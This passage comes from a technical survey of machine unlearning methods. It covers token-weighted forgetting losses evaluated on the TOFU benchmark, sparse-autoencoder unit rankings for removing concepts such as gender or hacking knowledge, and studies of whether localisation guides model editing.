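where *y*_i is the *i*-th token of the answer. This lowers the probability of "in the genre of" along with that of "Historical Fiction". The parameters that produce "of" in this sentence also produce it in others, so the model gets worse at writing in general.

### A benchmark of invented authors

It is hard to test whether a model has forgotten a real person, because nobody knows everything its training data contained about them. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, avoided this problem by using invented people. They had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors, with details such as birthplace, genre and parents' professions, and fine-tuned language models on all 4,000 pairs. The forget set contains 2, 10 or 20 of these authors, and the unlearned model is compared with a model fine-tuned only on the others.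 *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models.

One of its two main measures, forget quality, starts from a ratio for each question about a forgotten author:

truth ratio = (average probability of several wrong answers) / (probability of a paraphrase of the right answer)

Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model's ratios with the reference model's. A value above 0.05 means the test found no significant difference between the two models. The other measure, model utility, is the harmonic mean of nine scores on questions about the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts, so a single very low score pulls it down.

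Maini and colleagues tried four simple unlearning methods, and none did well. On Llama-2-7B, forget quality never rose above 0.01 when the model had to forget two authors. With larger forget sets, the models that forgot well became unusable. Some produced gibberish after two passes through the data, including an answer about an author's career that ended in "running running running".

The damage was greatest to knowledge most similar to what the model was meant to forget. In one test, the researchers combined gradient ascent on ten invented authors with ordinary training on the others. Answers about those other authors got much worse, answers about real authors got somewhat worse, and general knowledge barely changed.

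### Giving each token a weight

Token-weighted unlearning applies the forget loss to some tokens more than others:

loss = Σ_retain (−log p_i) + λ · Σ_forget z_i · log p_i

The first sum is the ordinary training loss on the retain set, and λ sets the strength of the forgetting. The weight *z*_i ranges from 0, which applies no forget loss to a token, to 1, which applies the full forget loss. A ranking of the tokens can supply these weights, so the problem is to find a good ranking.

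*Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) finds the relevant tokens by comparing the predictions of models fine-tuned on the forget set and on the retain set. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (Zhou, Zytko and colleagues, 2025) uses ChatGPT to pick them out, which exposes the private text to another model. Some researchers select all the nouns or named entities. In TOFU, these include the author's name, which the answer often repeats from the question.

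Other rules use only the model's own probabilities. *SHRED* (2026) treats the tokens with the lowest probabilities as the informative ones, since names and dates are harder to predict than stock phrases. Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, use entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

H_i = −Σ_v p(v) log p(v)

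Entropy can distinguish positions where the correct token has the same probability. Suppose that probability is 0.6 at two positions. At one, a single alternative has the remaining 0.4, much like a choice between "a" and "the", and the entropy is 0.67. At the other, 40 alternatives share the 0.4 equally, much like a choice among many possible surnames, and the entropy is 2.15.

Both rules can fail when a model has memorised the fact it should forget, because it then predicts the private word with high probability and low entropy, as it does a common word like "of".

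### Masking the question

Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, look for memorised facts by changing the question. Their method, TokenUnlearn, works as follows:

1. Mask every noun in the question.
2. For each token of the answer, measure how much its log-probability changes: Δ_i = | log p(y_i, original question) − log p(y_i, masked question) |.
3. Compute the entropy *H*_i with the original question.
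4. Rescale both measures so that the lowest value in the text is 0 and the highest is 1, and combine them as φ_i = 0.7 · Δ_i + 0.3 · H_i.
5. Apply the forget loss only to the top 20% of tokens.

A softer version gives every token a weight that grows with φ_i. Wu and Zhou added entropy to catch facts the model has learned only weakly, for which masking may change little.

Here is how the method might score the sentence about Carmen Montenegro, which answers the question "What genre of books does Carmen Montenegro predominantly write in?" The numbers are invented, and each word counts as one token.

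| Word | Probability, original question | Probability, nouns masked | Change in log-probability | Entropy | Score φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmen | 0.98 | 0.02 | 3.89 | 0.1 | 0.74 |
| predominantly | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.8 | 0.38 |
| of | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Historical | 0.90 | 0.15 | 1.79 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| Fiction | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

If the other five words score below 0.2, the top 20% consists of "Carmen" and "Historical". "Historical" is a good choice, and leaving out "Fiction" does little harm because it is easy to guess after "Historical". "Carmen" is a poor choice because it reveals nothing about her genre. It ranks first only because the model copies it from the question and can't do so when the name is masked.

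The name also causes a problem when it appears early in the answer, because masking the question then doesn't fully hide whom the sentence is about. "Carmen Montenegro" is still in the model's context when it reaches "Historical", so the change for "Historical" is smaller than it would be if the answer began with "She".

Unlike the attribution methods described so far, TokenUnlearn ranks parts of the output by how much they depend on the input. An engineer can't use its ranking to find which word of the question triggered the private answer, but that matters little here because the forget loss acts on output tokens.

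Wu and Zhou tested the method on 20 TOFU authors with four forget losses. Gradient ascent is the simplest. WGA gives a token less weight as its probability falls, and NPO (negative preference optimisation) does something similar by comparing the model with the original. RMU moves the model's activations towards a random direction. The table gives extraction strength for Llama-2-7B, which is 1 if the model can reproduce an answer word for word from the question alone and lower if it must first be given part of the answer. The original model scored 0.84 on the retain set and 0.81 on the forget set.

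| Forget loss | Retain set: all tokens | Retain set: top 20% | Forget set: all tokens | Forget set: top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WGA | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| NPO | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| RMU | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.07 |

Selecting tokens improved both forgetting and retention for every loss. The gain on the retain set was largest for gradient ascent and smallest for WGA, which already did the least damage. When Wu and Zhou raised the share of tokens selected from 20% to 60%, most of the advantage disappeared.

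The experiments didn't include a test on a random 20% of tokens, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the ranking. Unlearning fewer tokens could explain why the model retained more of its other knowledge, but it wouldn't easily explain why the model also forgot more of the target text.

Wu and Zhou also offer a mathematical argument. They treat the update as a sum of one gradient per token, in which some tokens contribute "signal" that removes the target and the rest contribute "noise" that damages other abilities. If only *K* of a text's *T* tokens matter and the others produce most of the noise, selecting the right ones improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor on the order of *T*/*K*. But the argument assumes that the average gradients of the two kinds of token are perpendicular. Tokens in a real network share parameters, so these gradients are unlikely to be exactly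 perpendicular. The argument also does not cover cases where the ranking picks "Carmen".

### Choosing tokens by what it costs to forget them

Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, define the right tokens by the harm that forgetting them would do. A model that stops producing "of" will do badly on the retain set. A model that stops naming Carmen Montenegro's genre can still answer every question about other authors. Yüce and colleagues call the cost of forgetting a set of tokens *A* its retain conflict:

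κ(A) = min_θ [ R(θ) − R* + Σ_(i in A) ( ℓ_i(θ) − ℓ_min ) ]

*R*(θ) is the loss on the retain set with parameters θ, and *R\** is its lowest possible value. ℓ_i is the forget loss on token *i*, and ℓ_min is the lowest possible forget loss on any token. The expression in brackets adds the damage to the retain set to the amount of forgetting still to be done, and κ is the smallest total that any model could achieve. κ is near zero if some model could forget all the tokens in *A* with almost no damage to the retain set.

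The recovery theorem rests on a separation assumption. The tokens must divide into targets, which the model can forget all together with a loss of at most ε, and structural tokens, each of which incurs a loss of at least ε + δ on its own, where δ > 0. Minimising the combined loss jointly over the model's parameters and the choice of a fixed number of tokens then selects only targets, provided that number is no larger than the number of targets. If the two numbers are equal, it selects all the targets.

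Suppose there are three targets with a combined penalty of at most 1, and every structural token has a penalty of at least 5. Adding tokens to a set never lowers its penalty, so any three tokens that include a structural one, such as "of", have a penalty of at least 5. The three targets are therefore the better choice. If the engineer asked for four tokens, however, the fourth would have to be structural.

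An engineer doesn't know the right number in advance, and nobody can find the exact minimum for a real language model. The separation also depends on the assumption that narrow exceptions harm performance on the retain set. But a large network could in principle learn to avoid "of" after this one sentence about Carmen Montenegro and keep using it everywhere else, with almost no harm to that performance. Although such an exception may be hard to reach through training, the definition of κ covers every model the network could represent. Yüce and colleagues say that the separation may hold only approximately in natural language.

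Computing the cost of each token separately would mean optimising the whole model once per token. Their practical method, Alternating Token-Weighted Unlearning (ATWU), learns the weights during unlearning instead:

z_i = σ( w · h_i )

Here *h*_i is the list of activations for token *i*, *w* is a direction that ATWU learns, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Every token starts with a weight of ½. Training then updates *w* once for every five updates of the language model. Extra terms in the loss push the weights towards 0 or 1 and keep their average near a chosen value. Without the term for the average, the model forgot much less.

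Timing also matters. When Yüce and colleagues trained *w* on the original model, before any unlearning, it failed to find the private words because the model predicted the memorised answers so confidently that they gave almost no signal. In an ablation on a small model, where the ideal score is 100, unlearning scored 26.1 with weights from the original model and 66.6 when the weights and the model changed together. Reusing the finished weights on a fresh copy of the model scored 71.6, so a fixed ranking can work well, provided it comes from a model that has already begun to forget.

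The criterion resembles the earlier rule of removing a feature only if performance on the retain set stays high. It suits private facts better than shortcuts, because knowing one author's genre helps little in answering questions about the other authors.

### How well the rankings find the right words

Yüce and colleagues checked the rankings against labels from Zhou and colleagues, who had asked ChatGPT-4o to mark the words that directly answer each question. ChatGPT-4o was told not to mark the author's name unless the question asked for it. In three repeat runs on the smallest forget set, the lists of marked words overlapped by 87% to 91%, so the labels are fairly consistent, though they are one model's judgement.

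The measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen labelled token ranks above a randomly chosen unlabelled token from the same text. A random ranking scores 50% and a perfect one scores 100%.

| Ranking | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Saturation: highest probability first | 33 |
| Methods that compare auxiliary models | 54 to 63 |
| Importance (lowest probability first), entropy, or nouns | 67 to 68 |
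| ATWU | 75 |

Saturation scores 33, worse than chance, because it ranks predictable words such as "of" at the top. Importance reverses that ranking, so it scores about 67. The best earlier rules therefore do no better than reversing Saturation. ATWU does better, but it still ranks a labelled word below an unlabelled one a quarter of the time.

Koh and colleagues used a different set of labels for the same benchmark and got a better result for entropy, at least 72 on the same scale. The two entropy results differ by at least four points, more than half of ATWU's lead. Neither study tested TokenUnlearn's ranking, and Wu and Zhou compared only the models it produced.

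### Perfect labels with the wrong loss

Yüce and colleagues tested whether a better ranking produces better unlearning by replacing the ranking with the labels themselves, which score perfectly on the AUROC test.

They judged the results by unlearning quality, which is forget quality minus retain degradation, with negative values counted as zero. They asked several rephrased versions of each question about a forgotten author, with and without examples about other authors, and a language model graded the answers. Forget quality (a different measure from TOFU's) is the percentage by which the most revealing answers improved on the original model's. Retain degradation is the percentage by which answers about the other authors got worse. The table gives unlearning quality for a one-billion-parameter model with 20 authors to forget.

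| Where the forget loss applies | Plain gradient ascent | Saturated loss |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens, with no separate ranking | 24.8 | 41.5 |
| Tokens weighted by ATWU | 27.2 | 58.5 |
| Labelled tokens only | 39.5 | 86.2 |

With plain gradient ascent, perfect labels scored 39.5. The saturated loss scored 41.5 without labels, even though its implicit ranking scored 33 in the AUROC test. Each figure comes from a single run, so the two-point difference means little. Changing the loss while keeping the perfect labels raised the score from 39.5 to 86.2, a difference far too large to dismiss in the same way.

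The saturated loss, which Yüce and colleagues took from *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025), is the one used in WGA. It multiplies each token's loss by a power of the token's own probability:

ℓ_i = p_i^β · log p_i

Plain gradient ascent minimises log *p*, which has no lower limit. Lowering a token's probability from 1 to 0.01 reduces log *p* by 4.6, and lowering it from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduces it by another 4.6. Further suppressing a word that the model has practically forgotten therefore improves the objective as much as making the model forget it in the first place. This extra suppression changes parameters that the model uses for other sentences.

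With the saturated loss and β = 1, the multiplier is 0.9 for a token with a probability of 0.9 and 0.01 for a token with a probability of 0.01, so the push fades as the model forgets. The loss can't fall below −1/(eβ), where e is about 2.718. The recovery theorem applies only to forget losses with a lower limit like this one, so it doesn't cover plain gradient ascent.

A ranking can identify which words' probabilities should fall, but not how far. A private word's probability shouldn't end up near zero, because even a model that was not trained on the private text can often predict part of an answer from the rest of the sentence. Koh and colleagues measured the average probability of the informative tokens in a reference model that was not trained on the 20 authors to be forgotten, and it was 0.415. Entropy-weighted unlearning lowered the original model's average from 0.957 to the same figure.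 When there were ten authors to forget, plain gradient ascent lowered the average too far, to 0.309, compared with 0.384 in the reference model.

Even a loss that weakens as the model forgets can lower the probabilities of words it doesn't target. Zhou and colleagues used one such loss, NPO, to make Llama-2-7B forget ten authors, and model utility fell from 0.76 to 0.11. Restricting the loss to the words ChatGPT selected helped, but utility still fell by about three-quarters. The probabilities of the unselected words also fell, although the forget loss didn't include them.

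The likely reason, according to Zhou and colleagues, is that a model scores every possible next token and then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. It can therefore make "Historical" less probable by lowering that word's score or by raising thousands of other scores, but raising the others distorts its predictions everywhere. Zhou and colleagues changed the loss to act directly on the selected word's score and added ordinary training on the unselected words. Utility then stayed at 0.67, and forget quality was the same as before.

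ATWU's final version also puts the learned weight into the loss's exponent, as *p*^(β*z), so that the push fades fastest for the tokens with the highest weights. This raised unlearning quality from 58.5 to 78.1, close to the 86.2 that the saturated loss achieved with perfect labels. Plain gradient ascent with ATWU's weights scored 27.2, so most of the improvement over it came from the loss.

Token weights also can't control what the model writes next. Koh and colleagues point out that a language model generates each word based on the ones it has already written, so a small change near the start of an answer can change the rest, including words whose weights were zero.

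### Small requests and scattered knowledge

On a larger model with eight billion parameters, ATWU scored 91.7 for unlearning quality when forgetting 20 authors. RMU, which doesn't rank tokens, came close with 85.9. RMU had scored much lower in earlier comparisons, and Yüce and colleagues attribute the difference to tuning, particularly which layer to change. Another method without a ranking scored 88.3, but its model wrote very repetitive text. ATWU also did best on a benchmark about ten real public figures, scoring 58.7 against 51.9 for the next-best method, though the model lost more than a fifth of its performance on related questions.

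The same study casts some doubt on TokenUnlearn's results, because Wu and Zhou's evidence for better forgetting on TOFU relies partly on extraction strength, which counts only exact wording. A model that changes the last word of an answer can score zero on this measure and still reveal the fact when someone rephrases the question. In the study, a method that selects nouns had almost the same gap in extraction strength between the retain and forget sets as ATWU (0.712 against 0.717), but its unlearning quality was only 35.4, against 78.1 for ATWU.

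ATWU did poorly when the forget set was small. With two authors to forget, covered by forty question-answer pairs, it scored 29.5 on the smaller model and 50.0 on the larger one. A method that trains the model to prefer a substitute answer, without ranking tokens, scored 72.2 and 70.6. Forty pairs evidently gave ATWU too little to learn from. This is a serious limitation for privacy, because a deletion request may concern one person and a handful of sentences. For a request that small, someone could mark the private words by hand and use those labels with a saturated loss.

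Marking words works less well when the knowledge to be removed isn't tied to particular words. WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge about biology and computer security, requires removing a whole area of expertise. Zhou and colleagues warn that such knowledge is spread across the wording of many passages, so labelling individual words may miss it. Wu and Zhou's selection still helped slightly on this benchmark. With NPO on Llama-2-7B, accuracy on the biology questions fell from 64.1% to 34.7% when the loss covered all tokens, and to 32.8% when it covered the top 20%. Koh and colleagues compared entropy weights with a simple rule that selects named entities on another model. Both left biology accuracy at 36.45%, but the simple rule removed slightly more knowledge about computer security.

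## Ranking concepts inside the model

Many different words in a biography can reveal a person's gender, just as they can reveal an area of expertise. The clue may be a pronoun, a first name, a women's college or a mention of maternity leave, so an engineer who deleted all the pronouns would leave the other clues in place. A language model may combine such clues into an internal signal for "this person is a woman". If an engineer can find that signal, they can rank and remove the concept itself instead of the words that reveal it.

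### Units from a sparse autoencoder

Single neurons are poor candidates for such signals, because most of them respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations in terms of a much larger set of units, only a few of which are active at once. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the activations *x* at one point in a language model as

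x = f₁(x)·v₁ + f₂(x)·v₂ + … + b + ε(x)

Each *v*_i is a fixed direction in the space of activations, *f*_i(*x*) is the strength of unit *i* on input *x*, *b* is a constant, and ε(*x*) is the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training penalises the size of ε and the total strength of the units, and the second penalty keeps most units at zero. In this study, the autoencoder had 64 times as many units as activations.

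The autoencoder learns without labels, so people have to work out afterwards what each unit represents, usually by reading the texts that activate it most. Crowdworkers found the units significantly easier to interpret than neurons. On a task that involved matching verbs to their subjects, fewer than 100 units and error terms explained most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. This comparison somewhat overstates the units' advantage, because a single error term can cover many dimensions.

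### Scoring the units

One type of score estimates how much a unit affects the output. Marks and colleagues define the effect of switching off unit *i* as

effect_i(x) = m(x with unit i set to 0) − m(x)

where *m* is the quantity to explain, such as a classifier's error. This is occlusion applied to a unit instead of a patch of pixels. Running the model once for every unit would take too long, so they estimate all the effects from gradients:

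effect_i(x) ≈ (∂m/∂f_i) · (0 − f_i(x))

If a unit has a strength of 3 and the slope is 0.5, switching it off should lower *m* by about 1.5. This estimate was too low for some early parts of the network, so the researchers used slopes at ten points between the unit's actual strength and zero in their experiments, as integrated gradients do. They added up a unit's effects over the positions in each text and averaged the totals over all texts, so positive and negative effects can cancel.

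The other type of score uses only the unit's activation. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, compute

ratio_i = (squared activation on the forget set) / (squared activation on the retain set)

One way to rank units inside the model is to divide each unit's activation on the forget set by its activation on the retain set, discard units with a low ratio, and rank the rest by their activation on the forget set. Suppose the forget set is about hacking and the cut-off ratio is 10. A punctuation unit with an activation of 9 on both sets has a ratio of 1, so it is discarded. A unit for cyberattacks has activations of 6 and 0.2, a ratio of 30. A unit for one obscure hacking tool has activations of 0.2 and 0.004, a ratio of 50. Both stay, and the cyberattack unit ranks first because it is more active on the forget set.

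A high activation score doesn't show that the model uses the unit. A unit could be active in every biography of a woman and have no effect on the profession a classifier predicts for her. Effect scores avoid this problem, but they apply only to the output the researcher chose.

### Switching off gender

Marks and colleagues used effect scores in a method called SHIFT, which removes shortcuts from a classifier. They trained a classifier on biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. Nothing in this data distinguishes profession from gender, so methods that rebalance the groups have no exceptions to work with. Linear concept erasure would also need separate gender labels. SHIFT needs neither:

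1. Rank the units by their estimated effect on the classifier's error, and keep those above a threshold. There were 67.
2. Have a person read the texts that activate each unit, look at the words it promotes, and decide whether it is relevant to the task. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, most obviously those that promoted language associated with women.
3. Set the irrelevant units to zero whenever the classifier runs.
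4. Optionally, train the edited classifier further on the same biographies.

They tested the result on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Gender accuracy in the table is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female. A classifier that ignored gender would score about 50%.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, worst group |
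|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons off, chosen using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 units off, chosen using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The original classifier mostly detected gender. SHIFT removed nearly all of its dependence on gender, and with further training the classifier almost matched one trained on balanced data.

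The two rows with 55 units turned off show how much the choice of units matters. The researchers chose one set by using gender labels to find the 55 units with the most influence on gender accuracy, and the other by their own reading. Both sets came from the same list of 67, so they share at least 43 units. Yet accuracy on the worst group was 13 points higher with the units chosen by reading. This may be because some units with a strong influence on gender accuracy also helped to identify the profession.

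About 82% of the top units were irrelevant to the task, compared with 14% of the top features in *Salient ImageNet*. A high rank was a good reason to suspect a unit here because the researchers had made gender a perfect shortcut. They also knew what the shortcut was when they judged the units, and the language model had only 70 million parameters.

Step 2 takes the most work. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) had a language model do this step, which made SHIFT fast enough to use as a test of autoencoders. The test distinguished between autoencoders with different designs and training settings, so SHIFT's performance depends on the autoencoder as well as the classifier.

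A ranking of units leaves out anything the autoencoder misses. In the original study, the error term ε accounted for 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations, and deleting it from the main pathway severely disrupted the model. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the analysis of the biography classifier with other autoencoders, including one fine-tuned for a specialised purpose, and still found error terms that affected the output. A shortcut could persist in these terms, where nobody can read it. Little can have persisted in SHIFT's own test, because gender accuracy fell to 54.0%.

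### Using units to guide changes to the weights

SHIFT doesn't change the language model's parameters, so anyone with a copy of the model can switch the units back on. Wang and colleagues developed a method called SSPU that uses a ranking of units to change the parameters. They applied it to the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, targeting the computer security part of WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge.

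SSPU takes the directions *v*_i of the units at the top and bottom of the ranking, using 1,024 units in this experiment. Training pushes the model's activations on hacking texts towards a random mixture of the bottom directions, which have little to do with hacking. It also keeps the activations on ordinary texts close to their original values and penalises weight changes outside the top directions.

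The comparison methods included RMU, which doesn't use a ranking, and steering, which subtracts a large multiple of one unit's direction while the model runs. The steered unit represented cyber threats. The last three columns report scores for general knowledge, resistance to common falsehoods, and school mathematics.

| Method | Hacking questions | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
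| Original model | 37.6% | 56.8% | 49.2% | 43.8% |
| RMU | 27.1% | 56.0% | 47.1% | 39.8% |
| Steering, strength 200 | 29.9% | 35.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Steering, strength 500 | 27.1% | 25.1% | 0% | 0% |
| SSPU | 23.9% | 55.6% | 48.5% | 42.1% |

Steering on a single well-labelled unit badly damaged the model. SSPU removed more of the targeted knowledge and preserved nearly all of the model's other abilities. Its lead over RMU in forgetting is smaller than it appears, because guessing on the four-option hacking questions scores 25% and RMU was already within about two points of that. The ranking may have helped more with retention, since the model lost 1.7 points in mathematics with SSPU and 4 with RMU.

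SSPU was also more robust when Wang and colleagues rewrote the hacking questions as stories, role-play or hypothetical cases. The model steered at strength 200 answered 33% to 42% correctly, while the SSPU model answered at most 25% correctly.

### Objects, emotions and backgrounds in images

Li, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *SAUCE*, applied the idea to models that describe pictures in words. They attached an autoencoder to the second-to-last layer of the part that processes images. In the smaller of their two models, LLaVA-v1.5-7B, it had 65,536 units. To find the units for a concept, they compared images with and without it:

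score_i = (unit i's share of total activation with the concept) − (its share without the concept)

A unit that accounts for 2% of the activation on pictures of trains and 0.1% on other pictures scores 1.9 percentage points for "train". While the model runs, SAUCE multiplies the strength of the highest-scoring units by −0.5, which reverses their contribution instead of cancelling it.

The researchers tested 60 concepts, both concrete (objects and sports) and abstract (colours, emotions and materials). The table compares SAUCE on LLaVA with preference optimisation, which retrains the model on examples of the concept and was one of the two strongest alternatives.

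| Measure | Concrete: preference optimisation | Concrete: SAUCE | Abstract: preference optimisation | Abstract: SAUCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the concept out of descriptions | 74.6% | 86.3% | 61.3% | 83.1% |
| Denies the concept when asked | 77.9% | 91.5% | 64.6% | 87.4% |
| Keeps other concepts of the same type | 84.7% | 90.6% | 80.3% | 82.7% |
| Keeps concepts of other types | 90.5% | 93.7% | 84.8% | 83.4% |

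SAUCE did worse on abstract concepts than on objects, which Li and colleagues suggest may be because objects have more separate and localised representations. The model also gave false descriptions instead of just leaving out the removed concept. With "volleyball" removed, it described a volleyball player as holding a tennis ball on a tennis court. With "bird" removed, it described a bird on a branch as a cat on "a surface", so the description lost the branch too.

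The same autoencoder worked on a larger version of LLaVA with an identical image module, and that model left out the concept 84.3% of the time. A version that took higher-resolution images left it out 59.0% of the time, and its score for general abilities was 40.7%, compared with 90.1% for the original. An engineer who updates the image module may therefore need to train a new autoencoder. Training this one took about 54 hours on one high-end processor.

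Units can also help reduce ordinary classifiers' reliance on shortcuts. *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, presented in April 2026) uses Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds. In the training images, 95% of water birds are on water and 95% of land birds are on land, so a classifier can use the background as a shortcut. The researchers ranked the units by how strongly their activation correlated with the presence of the shortcut, muted the top 1%, and left the classifier's final layer unchanged.

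With 25 labelled images for each combination of bird and background, muting raised a ResNet50 network's accuracy on the worst group from 67.9% to 83.3%. Deep Feature Reweighting, which retrains the last layer, reached 78.4% with the same labels. On photographs of skin lesions, where coloured bandages are a shortcut for "benign", muting raised worst-group accuracy from 33.5% to 74.9%, while reweighting lowered it to 20.6%. Muting also worked when the labelled images all came from one class, such as water birds on both backgrounds.

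Muting worked less well on AlexNet, an older network, where it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 20.2% to 41.2%, compared with 58.4% for reweighting. On ResNet50, accuracy rose sharply as the first units were muted, then stayed level until more than 70% were muted. The cut-off therefore doesn't have to be precise, but most of the ranking evidently makes little difference. The study doesn't report the effect of muting a random 1% of units, which would show how much the top of the ranking matters.

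### Whether importance shows where to intervene

These methods assume that the places with the highest scores are the best places to intervene. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this assumption for facts in language models, using a method called causal tracing. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model assigned "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. After the researchers added noise to the name of the building, the probability was 0.001. Tracing restores the original activations in a few layers and measures how much of the lost probability returns:

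tracing effect = [p(restored) − p(noisy)] / [p(original) − p(noisy)]

If restoring some layers brought the probability back to 0.462, their tracing effect would be 0.5.

Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. They then used ROME, which rewrites weights in a single layer, to replace each fact with a false one, and repeated this at different layers. Edits were generally no more successful at layers with a large tracing effect, though they should have been if a fact is easiest to change where the model stores it. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's usual target, and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

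ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there may have been little variation for tracing to explain. The researchers also tried other editing methods and other tasks, including erasing a fact, which is the closest to unlearning. Tracing never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variation. The researchers suggest that many layers could store a given fact, though only some do, and that a change in one layer can override what the others contribute.

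This result is less damaging to SHIFT than to methods that change weights. SHIFT's score estimates the effect of switching a unit off, which is what SHIFT then does. Causal tracing measures the effect of restoring activations, but ROME rewrites weights. An engineer who uses a ranking of activations to choose which weights to retrain is relying on a connection that Hase and colleagues couldn't find.

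### The case for better localisation

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree that scores based on the final output are a poor guide to what to edit, but they think a different kind of localisation works. (This is Phillip Guo, not the Guo of *Efficient Attribute Unlearning*.) In their account, some layers look up a fact, such as an athlete's sport, and add it to the activations, and other components then extract it and turn it into an answer. Scores based on the output rank the extraction components higher. Editing those components can stop the model from answering one form of question, but the fact stays in the activations, where another form of question can still retrieve it.

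To find the lookup layers for athletes, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict the sport from each layer's activations, and chose the layers where accuracy rose quickly. They then retrained only those layers to give 16 or 64 athletes a different sport. On multiple-choice questions, which the training hadn't used, these models gave the new sport over 40 percentage points more often than models edited elsewhere.

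Edits to the lookup layers were also harder to undo. When the researchers retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes, up to 63% of the facts about the other half came back after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. The researchers also tested edits to randomly chosen components with the same number of parameters. However, the advantage nearly disappeared when the edit covered every athlete in a sport, and the researchers had to find the lookup layers through manual analysis.

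These experiments leave it uncertain where the facts are stored. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) removed that uncertainty by choosing the location themselves. They trained language models on the personal details of invented people, and training on each group of people could change only that group's randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. They could then score how well an unlearning method targeted the right weights, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

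For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, while a simple method that was told the true location scored 0.915, more or less by design. Yet the existing method suppressed the addresses almost as well. The informed method had a larger advantage when the researchers briefly trained the unlearned models on other people's details and then asked for the forgotten addresses, of which it leaked the fewest. For phone and driving licence numbers, the two methods resisted this attack equally well.

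Accurate localisation therefore seems to matter more for making forgetting last than for stopping the model from giving the answer. Localisation may be less useful in practice than in this experiment, because the researchers confined each person's details to a small set of weights. Ordinary training may spread those details so widely that no such set exists.

### Ranking individual weights

An engineer could also skip concepts and rank the weights directly. SalUn, a widely used method from 2024, computes how steeply the loss on the forget set changes with each weight and updates only the weights where the loss changes most steeply. Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, tested whether this ranking helps. They made a small image classifier forget one class at a time by training it on wrong labels,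 updating either SalUn's top half of the weights, a random half, or all of them.

In every case, the model stopped giving the forgotten label. The researchers then tried to recover the class from the activations. They averaged the activations of five example images and checked whether new images of the class were close to that average. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they recovered 93.2% of the images after SalUn, 93.9% after random selection and 93.6% after updating everything, compared with 41.5% for a model retrained without the class.

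According to the paper, about 92% of the forget gradient's squared size was in the last part of the network before any weights were selected, so all three versions changed much the same layers. The ranking also contained little information about the class. On a scale from 0 to 1, SalUn's selections for two different classes overlapped by 0.397, nearly the same as the 0.395 overlap with weights chosen from the retained data. Random selections would overlap by 0.333.

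Another experiment partly contradicts this explanation. Habbati and colleagues froze the last block of the network so that all the changes happened in earlier layers, and accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to between 0% and 4%. On CIFAR-100, the location of the changes did affect how much they could recover, which was 59.0% after early changes and 25.5% after SalUn, the same as after retraining. But a linear classifier could still identify the forgotten class about equally well in both cases, so SalUn had rearranged the activations without erasing the class.

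The study covers one network design and the removal of whole classes, so its results may not apply to a hospital marker or a language model. It recommends changing the loss rather than refining the choice of weights. The token experiments support this, since a better loss improved unlearning even when the labels were already perfect.

### Concepts that split or blend

Units avoid some of the problems with weights because people can interpret them, but units and concepts don't always match one to one. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) argues that autoencoders don't reveal a single correct set of units. This affects a ranking because a concept's position can depend on how many units represent it.

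Suppose gender contributes 6 points to a classifier's score, medical vocabulary 3 and academic vocabulary 2. If an autoencoder has one unit for each concept, gender ranks first. A larger autoencoder might split gender into four units, for pronouns, first names, family words and women's colleges, with 1.5 points each. All four would then rank below both kinds of vocabulary, although the classifier hasn't changed. An engineer who switched off the top unit would remove gender with the first autoencoder and medical vocabulary with the second.

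Redundant units can rank even lower. If the next layer responds whenever any of the four is active, all four could score zero. Occlusion can likewise give zero to both features when a model takes their maximum.

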